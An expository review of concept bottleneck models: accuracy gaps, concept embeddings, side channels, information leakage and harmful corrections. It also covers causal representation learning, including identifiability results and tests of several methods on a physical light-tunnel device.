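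The real bird list is complete in this respect. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species has its own combination of majority labels, so a model that predicted all 112 labels correctly could identify every bird. But these labels can contain information that the photograph does not. A sparrow facing away from the camera, for example, still has the label "yellow chest". The data-processing inequality limits only concepts that a network computes from the image, so correcting a bottleneck model's concepts with the labels can make it more accurate than any network that has only the photograph.

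Saralajew and colleagues also examined the original annotations, which describe what a crowdworker saw in each photograph. These agree with the majority labels only 82% of the time. The best classifier trained on the original annotations alone identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 72.6% for a standard joint bottleneck that used the images. A model limited to the visible attributes might do better than 37.5%, because the annotations are noisy and a network can use shades of colour that a yes or no leaves out. But the gap is so large that much of the bottleneck model's accuracy probably comes from something other than the visible attributes. If so, a model that uses only what its concepts mean would lose far more accuracy than the few points Koh and colleagues measured.

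On the knees, the list of findings was close to complete, because radiologists define the grade in terms of them. A bottleneck can then be more accurate than an end-to-end network, since the inequality concerns the best possible predictor and real networks have to learn from limited data. Koh and colleagues worked out a simple linear case with d input values, k concepts, noise variance σ_C² in the concepts and noise variance σ_Y² in the label. With many training examples, the excess error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of the end-to-end model, is at most

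((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Excess error is the part of the error that comes from limited data. If there are 100 times as many inputs as concepts, and the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. This calculation assumes that the label depends on the input only through the listed concepts, so it does not apply if the list is incomplete.

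### More concepts, concept embeddings and side channels

The most direct remedy for an incomplete list is to add the missing concepts, which preserves the design but is expensive. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, note that annotating m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. More concepts also create more opportunities for error. In one of their benchmarks, a model checks a completed Sudoku grid through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the grid is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. If each check has an independent 1% chance of error, the model will reject about 24% of valid grids. Concepts that are too rare to learn can also do harm, and Koh and colleagues removed eight rare findings from the knee data partly because including them had made the grades less accurate. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*,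 note that more concepts can make a model's explanations more complete but harder to interpret.

Another remedy is to keep the list and let each concept carry more information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single number with a vector, called a concept embedding. From the image, the network computes one vector c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and another, c⁻, for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

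p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

When a concept is present, a person can correct the model's prediction by setting p to 1, which selects c⁺. During training, the researchers also randomly replaced each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time, so that the model would respond well to corrections. On a dataset of celebrity faces with only six attributes and 256 classes, the embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

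This remedy weakens the exclusion claim, because both vectors come from the image and can carry anything that helps predict the label. On bird photographs, Saralajew and colleagues found that their embedding model was 76.9% accurate, while a simple classifier given only its concept probabilities reached 69.7%. When they trained the embedding model on the original annotations of each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A person who inspects the probabilities therefore sees only part of what determines the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their model tolerated a few wrong corrections, and suggested that even the wrong vector still carries useful information about the label. This tolerance protects users from their own mistakes, but it is also a sign that the vectors contain more than the named concepts.

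A side channel gives f some unnamed values z alongside the concepts, so the prediction becomes f(ĉ, z). The model can then match an end-to-end network even if the list of concepts is poor. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that z may contain the same information as a concept, in which case changing the concept alone does not remove that information from the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later found that correcting concepts had little effect on the accuracy of models with unnamed units in the bottleneck.

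Reliance on a side channel can at least be measured. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, compare each prediction with the one the model makes when z no longer depends on the image, and score the model by the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even in a task where the concepts were sufficient and f was flexible enough to use them. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions raised the scores. In one linear model, which predicted whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty shifted most of the weight from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

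The penalty is less useful when f is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear f cannot compute this label from the two concepts, even though they fully determine it. A side channel can supply the missing combinations, such as "the first but not the second". In experiments with sums of handwritten digits, Debot and Marra found that linear models were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. A simple, readable formula may therefore make the model depend more on the side channel, whose values people cannot read.

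### The accuracy gap in 2026

Many recent models avoid annotation by using concepts that a language model proposes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used features that GPT-3 had listed for each class from the class names. A second model, trained on images and text, scored how well each feature matched each image, and those scores replaced human labels. The researchers compared the resulting bottleneck with an unrestricted linear classifier that used the same pretrained image encoder.

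| Dataset and image encoder | Plain bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation | Unrestricted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | not given | 96.1% | 96.6% |

ImageNet100 has 100 kinds of object, and Places365 has 365 kinds of scene. Distillation here means training f to imitate the unrestricted classifier as well as to predict the labels. With the older ResNet-50 encoder, the gap after distillation was about 6 points on objects and 12 on scenes. With the much stronger Perception Encoder, it was less than half a point on objects. The last row also uses a different model to score the concepts than the first two rows do, and switching to that model while keeping ResNet-50 reduced the gap on objects to about 1 point.

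A small gap in accuracy does not establish that a model's predictions depend on what its named concepts mean. Many recent bottleneck models use a linear map W_c from the encoder's output h to the concepts, and another linear map W_f from the concepts to the label. The prediction is then W_f W_c h, which is a single linear map applied to h. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings of letters, and it still identified more than 85% of the ImageNet100 images. To address this, they made the first map non-linear, after which random strings reduced accuracy by about 25 points. The model still identified around 60% of the images using meaningless strings, compared with 1% for guessing.

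A stricter option is to pass only a yes or no for each concept. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that this made little difference on the birds, where accuracy was 67.3% compared with 67.5% for probabilities. On a set of small images in 100 classes, it reduced accuracy from 39.3% to 38.0%. Park then more than recovered the lost accuracy with a model that sorts images into typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, and still passes only yes-or-no values to f. It reached 72.4% on the birds and 40.0% on the small images. Correcting one concept also changes the probability of each combination, so confirming a black crown makes a black throat more likely without a second correction.

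It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird dataset, while only six used the knee X-rays. They propose judging models that assist experts by their accuracy after correction minus the accuracy of an uncorrected end-to-end model. A bottleneck model that is 5 points less accurate before correction could still be the better choice for a radiologist who has time to check two findings. The bird dataset is a poor test of this, because someone correcting a wing colour rarely has a practical decision that depends on the answer.

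## When concept scores carry more than the concepts

If the exclusion claim is true, the "white wing" score of a concept bottleneck model depends only on whether the bird has a white wing. In practice, these scores often carry other information too. This leakage can make a model more accurate than its concepts alone would allow, but because of it, accurately correcting a score can make the prediction worse.

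### Two species and one wing score

Suppose that two bird species are equally common and neither has a white wing. A network gives every photograph of the first species a white-wing score of 0.10 and every photograph of the second a score of 0.20. Both scores are below 0.5, so the network is right about the wing every time. But the output layer receives the scores themselves, and it can compute

s = 100 · (score − 0.15)

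and convert s into the probability of the second species, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0.10 gives s = −5 and a probability of 0.7%. A score of 0.20 gives s = 5 and a probability of 99.3%. The model identifies every bird correctly from a concept on which the two species do not differ.

Now an ornithologist looks at the photographs and replaces both scores with the true value, 0. Then s = −15 for every bird, so the model assigns them all to the first species. Correcting the scores has lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%.

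Joint training, which fits the concept scores and the output layer together, favors this arrangement. Suppose each loss is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Scores of 0.10 and 0.20 instead of 0 raise the concept loss by 0.16 on average but lower the label loss from 0.69 to 0.01. Giving more weight to the concept loss does not rule out leakage. The network could use scores of 0.01 and 0.02, which raise the concept loss by only 0.015, and the output layer could multiply the difference by 1,000 instead of 100.

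The concept loss penalizes a score for being far from the right value, but not for containing other information. Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega state the conclusion in the title of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference: *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

Leakage can also occur when the concept detectors never receive the label. A detector might give 0.20 to a species with pale grey wings because those wings look more like white ones. An output layer trained on those scores can learn to use the difference, but one trained on the true concept values, as in independent training, cannot.

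Researchers had identified both parts of the problem by 2021. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that an output layer can use continuous concept scores to obtain information about other concepts or the label, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which pixels influenced each score and found that a score can be accurate without depending on the part of the image that the concept describes.

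### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores for leakage. The first, concept-task leakage, compares what the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the label. Alshami and colleagues write it for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before the concepts are known. The first fraction is the share of that uncertainty that the predicted score ĉᵢ removes, and the second is the share that the true value cᵢ removes. A model's overall leakage is the average across concepts. In the wing example, the predicted score removes all the uncertainty about the species and the true value removes none, so the leakage is 1. If the output layer received only a yes or no, the leakage would be 0.

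The second score, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts. It is high when one predicted score reveals a lot about another, although the true value of the first concept reveals little about the true value of the second. Suppose the first species has a yellow chest and the second does not. The wing score then also indicates the chest colour, while the true wing value does not.

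In a small artificial task, Parisini and colleagues trained models to say "yes" when at least one of two concepts was present. When the concept loss had a low weight, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept itself. They found four main causes of leakage: too little weight on the concepts, an incomplete list of concepts, concept representations that can hold too much information, and an output layer of the wrong form. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) explain the last cause in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. If the output layer is linear but the true relation between concepts and label is not, correlated concepts can make up for each other's errors, and the model comes to rely on concepts that have nothing to do with the label.

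Parisini and colleagues report that both scores strongly predict how a model responds to corrections. But a low score can be misleading, as a benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues illustrates. They drew two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, distinguished by a known rule based on body parts such as the feet. They trained four kinds of concept model and measured the leakage in one training run of each.

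| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage because it predicts the robot's type directly from the image, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information. It predicts from the concepts only when someone corrects one of them. With the seven concepts that the true rule uses, allowing one accurate correction per robot lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model makes its predictions from the concepts.

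The two measures can also miss information that is spread over several concepts. In a contrived case with two species, a wing score could also encode a random bit, and a beak score could encode the same bit for one species and the opposite bit for the other. Neither score alone reveals the species or the other score, so both measures are zero, even though the two scores together identify every bird's species.

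A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as the true concept. The bird dataset gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a network could recognize the species first and then output that species' attributes. Its predicted concepts would match the labels exactly and its measured leakage would be zero, even if the wing in the photograph had no influence on the wing score. For the same reason, reducing each score to a yes or no is only a partial remedy. It removes the difference between 0.10 and 0.20, but the pattern of answers can still come from the species.

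### Shuffled labels and a model's own answers

Another way to look for leakage is the shuffled-concept test, in which researchers randomly reassign the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are no longer related to the image or its class. A model whose predictions depend on the concepts' meaning should therefore do no better than guessing.

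Park ran this test on a dataset with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1% accuracy. A bottleneck that passes only yes-or-no values scored 1.0%, as did Park's own latent-class model. A model that represents correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. A "label-free" model, whose concept labels come from software that compares images with text, scored 65.3%, about the same as with its proper labels. After normal training, correcting 50 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and raised the yes-or-no model's by 2 points.

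The test shows whether a design can carry information about the label beyond its concepts, but not how much a normally trained model does so. A model can also pass the test and still use shortcuts. If forest backgrounds predict black wings in the training set, a yes-or-no detector for black wings can learn to detect forests instead. Shuffling the labels destroys that correlation along with the legitimate ones, so the test won't reveal the problem.

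In a test that needs no retraining, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" concepts by replacing their scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. In the wing example, both scores would become 0 and accuracy would fall to 50%, although no answer had changed. On the robots, the plain bottleneck lost no accuracy when it was trained on accurate concept labels. When a language model had chosen the concepts and software had labelled them, substituting the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on the robots that received corrections. Substituting the true answers lowered it by the same amount, so the damage came from replacing the scores at all.

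Similar losses occurred on real images. For 25 species of birds, a bottleneck with human annotations was 39.6% accurate, and correcting all its concepts raised this to 70.6%. The same correction lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The comparison used only one training run of each model, but the difference is large. It suggests that ranking the two models by initial accuracy would favour the one that people cannot correct.

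On robots with accurate concept labels, rounding the concept embedding model's own answers lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, so the model depended on leaked information. Supplying the true answers raised accuracy by 18.0 points. A model can therefore leak a great deal and still benefit from corrections.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues gives the most detailed account of leakage on the bird dataset. A standard joint bottleneck agreed with the species-wide labels 94.8% of the time, while even the annotations that crowdworkers marked as definite agreed with them only 84% of the time. This suggests that the bottleneck was using more than the visible attributes.

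To find out where the extra information entered, Saralajew and colleagues trained concept detectors without the species label, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to their scores alone. They then limited how much of the image each feature could depend on. A standard ResNet-50 can combine evidence from most or all of the photograph, whereas each feature in the restricted networks depends on one small square. The concept score in these networks is the highest value found anywhere in the image.

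| Area each feature can use | Concept detection (50% is chance) | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 74.0% | 15.9% |

When the networks could use only 33-pixel squares, species accuracy fell from 72.1% to 42.8%, close to the 37.5% that the researchers had obtained from human descriptions of the same photographs. This suggests that much of the original accuracy came from the bird as a whole or its surroundings. But some of the drop occurred because the restricted networks were also worse at detecting concepts, measured by the probability that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. A small square may not contain enough of a wing to show its pattern. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that changing the network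 may have altered more than the area it could use.

A second comparison, which is easier to interpret, kept the 33-pixel squares but let the species label influence the concept detectors, as joint training does. Species accuracy rose from 42.8% to 55.0% while concept detection fell from 83.2% to 72.4%, so the scores had become more useful for identifying the species but less accurate about which concepts were present.

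Dividing the photograph into small squares makes it possible to trace each concept score to a place in it. When the network learned from species-wide labels, its head concepts scored highest near the head in 80% of cases, but its body concepts scored highest near the body in only 18%. Many wing, body and tail scores came from the head. The head is the best place to recognize a species, and in this setup the species determines the labels. When the network learned from labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

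The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the 33-pixel network, this lowered the concept's score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than blurring a random area did. In a concept embedding model, it lowered the score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than a random blur, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone checking the wing score to see why blurring the wing changed the prediction would find almost no difference.

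This is strong evidence against the exclusion claim for standard models trained on this dataset. It may overstate the problem elsewhere, because species-wide labels encourage this kind of leakage and some other labels, such as radiologists' findings for individual knees, do not have this defect.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga considers some leakage acceptable. Most real concept lists are incomplete, and a model without leakage has to discard the evidence they omit, whether or not it is sound. The amount of omitted evidence is I(Y; X | C), the information that the input X gives about the label Y beyond what the concepts C give.

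To estimate the loss in accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird dataset with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model, which had a side channel of 500 unnamed values, was 73.3% accurate, detected the concepts almost as well, and responded better to corrections.

The hybrid needed an additional training loss to achieve this. The loss measures the error in the predicted label after every concept has been set to its true value, which trains the output layer to use corrected concepts together with the unnamed values. Without it, several leaky models gained little or nothing from corrections.

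Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which requires the unnamed part R to hold the evidence that the concepts omit:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The second is localization, which requires the useful information about each concept to be in the component that a correction changes. In the wing example, the wing score contains information about the species, so correcting the score erases that information. A separate unnamed value could hold the same information, and the correction would not change it.

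To show that the hybrid used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest output weights for each species with those of the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values. Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched. The named concepts therefore seem to have mattered in much the same way in both models. But the comparison reveals little about the combined effect of the many smaller weights, and the hybrid's advantage of 26 points probably comes mostly from the unnamed values.

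Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may let shortcuts into the prediction and may severely weaken corrections under distribution shift, but replies that shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks. That is true, but named variables were supposed to keep shortcuts out. If a concept model is as exposed to them as any other network, it may still be useful for explanation and correction, but the main argument for calling it inherently safe no longer holds.

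An example from Parisini and colleagues helps show when extra information in a concept score is dangerous rather than harmless. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the image contains some evidence of spread, the model may learn to encode it in the grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade then unknowingly deletes that evidence, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

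The evidence here is legitimate, but where the model stores it creates the danger. Moving it to a separate unnamed value would make corrections safer, although the clinician still could not inspect it. Adding "cancer has spread" to the list, with data from a scan, would be better still. If the leaked information were instead a mark that one hospital prints on the slides of its sickest patients, storing it separately would not help, because the recommendation would be wrong wherever hospitals do not use that mark.

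Leakage therefore compensates for a missing concept only if the extra information is sound evidence, stays valid in use, and is not lost when concept scores are corrected. It endangers safety if the information is a shortcut, or if people use the concept scores to decide whether to trust a prediction. The leakage measures cannot distinguish these cases, because they count information about the label regardless of its source.

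### Corrections that make predictions worse

Even leakage that meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions can cause trouble. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average label loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the average before them. They proved that this harm can exceed any chosen amount even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof constructs special cases and uses a squared loss, which has no upper limit, so it establishes that large harm is possible without indicating how common it is.

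A simplified knee model that adds a bone spur score to an unnamed value illustrates the mechanism. The true spur score is 1 and the correct output is 1. The detector gives a score of 2, but the unnamed value is −1, so the output is still 1. When a radiologist corrects the spur score to 1, the unnamed value stays at −1 and the output falls to 0.

Correcting only some findings can make a model's prediction wrong, even if the model uses no unnamed values. Suppose a model adds two findings that should each be 1, but the detectors output 2 and 0, so the total is still right. Correcting only the first finding lowers the total to 1, and correcting the second as well restores it to 2. This matters in practice because a busy radiologist will check only a few findings.

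Verghese and colleagues measured the effect with 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts. For each list, they trained three hybrid models and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss term, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was higher at some intermediate stage than at the start.

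They then added a penalty for every single correction that raises the label loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before correction was about 78% in all three versions, so the protection hardly lowered it. Most of these increases were very small, and an order counted as harmful however slight the increase. But the increases are averages over many photographs, and the effect on a single bird could be much larger. Harm was greater for lists that left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

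These experiments assume that every correction is accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried less reliable correctors on their robots. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The plain bottleneck recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought when the expert corrected it, and 11% when the language model did. The language model was no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be.

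### Leakage when conditions change

If a new camera raised every score by 0.06, the two species with wing scores of 0.10 and 0.20 would get 0.16 and 0.26. Both scores give s = 1, so the model would classify both as the second species, and its accuracy would fall to 50%. Concept accuracy would not reveal the error, because all the wing scores would still be below 0.5 and it would remain perfect.

The robot images provide a measured example of a different shift. Skirzyński and colleagues drew ten foot shapes, five pointy and five flat, but used only six in the training images. In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of the other four. The rule for telling Glorps from Drents depended on whether the foot was pointy or flat, but the concept list contained only the six training shapes, as it might if annotators had listed what they saw in the training set.

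With every concept corrected, the plain bottleneck was right for 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others. Further correction could not help with the others, because the true value of all six foot concepts was "absent" for them. Overall, the bottleneck was still about 2 points less accurate than an end-to-end network, which reached 88%.

A leaky model could in principle use the image to fill this gap. The concept embedding model recorded the shape of unfamiliar feet. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of such robots told pointy from flat 99% of the time. But a classifier trained only on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The information was present in a form that the output layer had not learned to use. Across four runs without corrections, the embedding model correctly classified 90% of the robots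 with familiar feet and 76% of the others.

With every concept corrected, the embedding model reached 87.6% overall and the plain bottleneck reached 85.7%. Leakage thus made up for part of the missing concept, but not enough for the embedding model to overtake the end-to-end network.

A better list of concepts was more effective. When the list contained the general concept, pointy or flat, instead of the six shapes, the fully corrected plain bottleneck correctly classified 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 93% of the rest. This result depends on someone correcting every concept perfectly. Without corrections, the same model was 84.5% accurate overall, still below the end-to-end network.

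## Whether causal variables can be recovered from images of a light tunnel

In almost every system so far, someone chose the variables and supplied their true values for training. These labels cost money, and for some problems nobody knows which variables to label. Researchers in causal representation learning try to find the causal variables behind raw data such as images, and the causal links between them, without labels. If this worked reliably, the recovery claim would hold even for unlabelled data.

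Mathematically, unlabelled images alone are not enough to recover causal variables. Extra information can help in theory, but the methods that use it did badly on the light tunnel, a real and very simple optical device.

### Two codes for the same images

Take the aircraft on the runway again, and suppose that its offset z₁ and yaw z₂ are independent and, after rescaling, both follow a standard normal distribution. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees to get a rival code:

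u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder for the rival code can undo the rotation and then draw the picture as before. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies, so more images can't help to choose between them. But in the second model, changing u₁ both moves the aircraft sideways and turns it.

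The normal distribution makes this easy because it looks the same from every direction, but the problem also arises for distributions with visible axes, such as an evenly filled square. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent factors that have a density, there are infinitely many other codes with the same distribution in which every number depends on every factor. If the offsets and yaws fill a square evenly, for example, we can convert each to a normal variable through its percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert back. The new pair also fills the square evenly, but each of its numbers is a mixture of offset and yaw.

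A network may still happen to find the right axes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that leads some models to the right code. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting values and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. One of an engineer's models may well have separated the offset from the yaw, but the engineer would need labels to identify it.

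### Information that breaks the tie

Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as their order and scale. Single images don't make them identifiable, but pairs of images can. Suppose a camera takes two pictures and only the yaw changes between them. One number changes in the true code but both change in the rotated code, so a method that penalizes codes in which more numbers change will select the true axes.

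Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs are enough to separate the factors even if nobody knows which ones changed. Valentin's runway design relies on pairs like these. The proof assumes unlimited data, a known number of changes per pair, and independent, continuous factors that the image fully determines. The pairs must also vary enough that each factor has some chance of being the only one that two different pairs both leave unchanged. If the offset and yaw always changed together, no collection of pairs would separate them.

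The network encodes both images and measures how far the two encodings diverge in each slot. If a slot's divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, the network treats the slot as unchanged and replaces its two values with their average before redrawing the images. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.1, the midpoint is 1.6, so only the third slot counts as changed. This rule worked reliably in a study of over 15,000 models on five data sets, one of which consisted of real pictures of a robot arm.

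Other kinds of information can also help recover the factors. An intervention that shifts only the yaw will shift one number in the true code and two in the rotated one. If two instruments respond to different but overlapping sets of factors, anything their readings have in common must come from the shared factors. A video adds the order of events, and sometimes a record of which factor someone changed at each step. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* that labels for other tasks can be used to recover independent factors up to order and scale if there are as many labelled tasks as factors, each label is a noisy linear combination of the factors, and the factors are not normally distributed.

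These guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list six that are common where the extra information comes from interventions. Each intervention must alter exactly one variable, cut it off from its usual causes, and be paired with another intervention on the same variable. The two interventions in each pair must differ enough from each other. The samples must be independent, and the number of variables must be known. Any one of these assumptions may be reasonable, but real systems seldom satisfy all six.

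*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops several of these assumptions. In its theorem, an intervention may alter several unknown variables and leave their usual causes in place. The result is weaker, because each recovered variable may still have some of its direct causes mixed into it. For example, if a crosswind affects yaw, the method might return a mixture of yaw and wind, which nobody could check against a compass. Ng and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations.

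### A tunnel with five known inputs

According to *CausalVerse* (2025), researchers usually test these methods on either simplistic synthetic data with known causes or realistic tasks with unknown causes. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this choice by using a physical device whose inputs they set.

The light tunnel is a long box with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, are mounted on rotating frames between them. The five inputs are the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Sensors along the tunnel also record the light intensity, the current the lamp draws and the position of each polariser.

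The physics is simple. The camera's pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings, except where the image is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is the little that gets through even when the filters are at right angles. Angles of 10 and 40 degrees therefore dim the light exactly as much as angles of 20 and 50 degrees. To tell these settings apart, a model has to use the faint reflections off the polariser frames, which form a halo near the edge of the picture.

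Gamella and colleagues chose the inputs by computer, so they could make some depend on others in whatever way a method assumed. The test therefore covers only the step from causes to measurements, not whether causes outside the tunnel meet those assumptions. They regard it as a minimum standard. A method that fails in the tunnel will probably fail on harder problems, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

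### Three methods, real and simulated

The researchers tested one method from each of three families. They also ran each method on simulated data, with images generated by a small neural network and sensor readings calculated from formulas. The simulator has no noise, so the same inputs always give the same output.

The contrastive method learns to tell apart images from different environments. It received 60,000 images: 10,000 taken under the normal rules and 10,000 for each of five interventions, which shifted the average of one input at a time. The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each number in the code with one true input, in whichever way gives the highest average correlation:

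MCC = max over pairings of (1/d) · Σ |correlation(input j, its partner in the code)|,

where d is the number of inputs. The time-series method, CITRIS, received a sequence of images and a record of which input had been changed at each step. Its score is R², the share of an input's variance that a predictor can explain from the part of the code assigned to that input.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
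|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, mean correlation | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Time series, average R² from the right part of the code | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| Time series, highest R² from a wrong part | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images and badly on real ones, where five random starts produced very different causal graphs. A reversed arrow counts as two errors, and the researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph contains, so an error count of 2.0 means one wrong arrow. Without the true graph, a user would not know how many arrows to keep. Tuning did not make the method work on real images, where the average recovery score never rose above 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings.

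CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The part of the code assigned to one input sometimes predicted a different input, with an R² of about 0.6. The code contained information about the inputs in the wrong places, so an engineer who trusted the assignment would read the wrong variable in those cases.

The multiview method looks for what two sets of measurements have in common. The camera image depends on all five inputs, while the first group of light and current sensors depends only on the colours, so the shared part should be the colours. The method largely succeeded here, with an R² of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in the better settings of a tuning search.

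The researchers then paired the camera with one angle sensor at a time, so that the shared part was a single polariser angle. R² was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, even though the sensor's reading is almost a straight-line function of the angle. That figure is an average over two encoders, one for the camera and one for the sensor. The sensor's encoder had learned its simple task, so the camera's encoder had learned almost nothing about the angle. The second polariser's angle was easier to predict from the code for the colours, with an R² of about 0.6, because the rules for choosing the inputs made the angle correlate with the colours.

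The original abstract by Gamella and colleagues said that the methods "all fail to recover" the inputs. A corrected version says that the methods do not consistently recover them, which better describes the multiview results.

### Noise, and failures without noise

Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's poor results to noise. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera in complicated ways. The camera also adds noise, and the polariser angles change the relative strength of the flicker and the camera noise. The theory behind the method can allow for noise that is simply added to the image, but this noise is more complicated, and the available software assumes no noise at all. The method has to detect small changes in the distribution of its learned representation, which noise could easily hide.

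This is probably right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. The simulator also smooths away some detail in the reflections off the polariser frames, and those reflections reveal the individual angles. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test.

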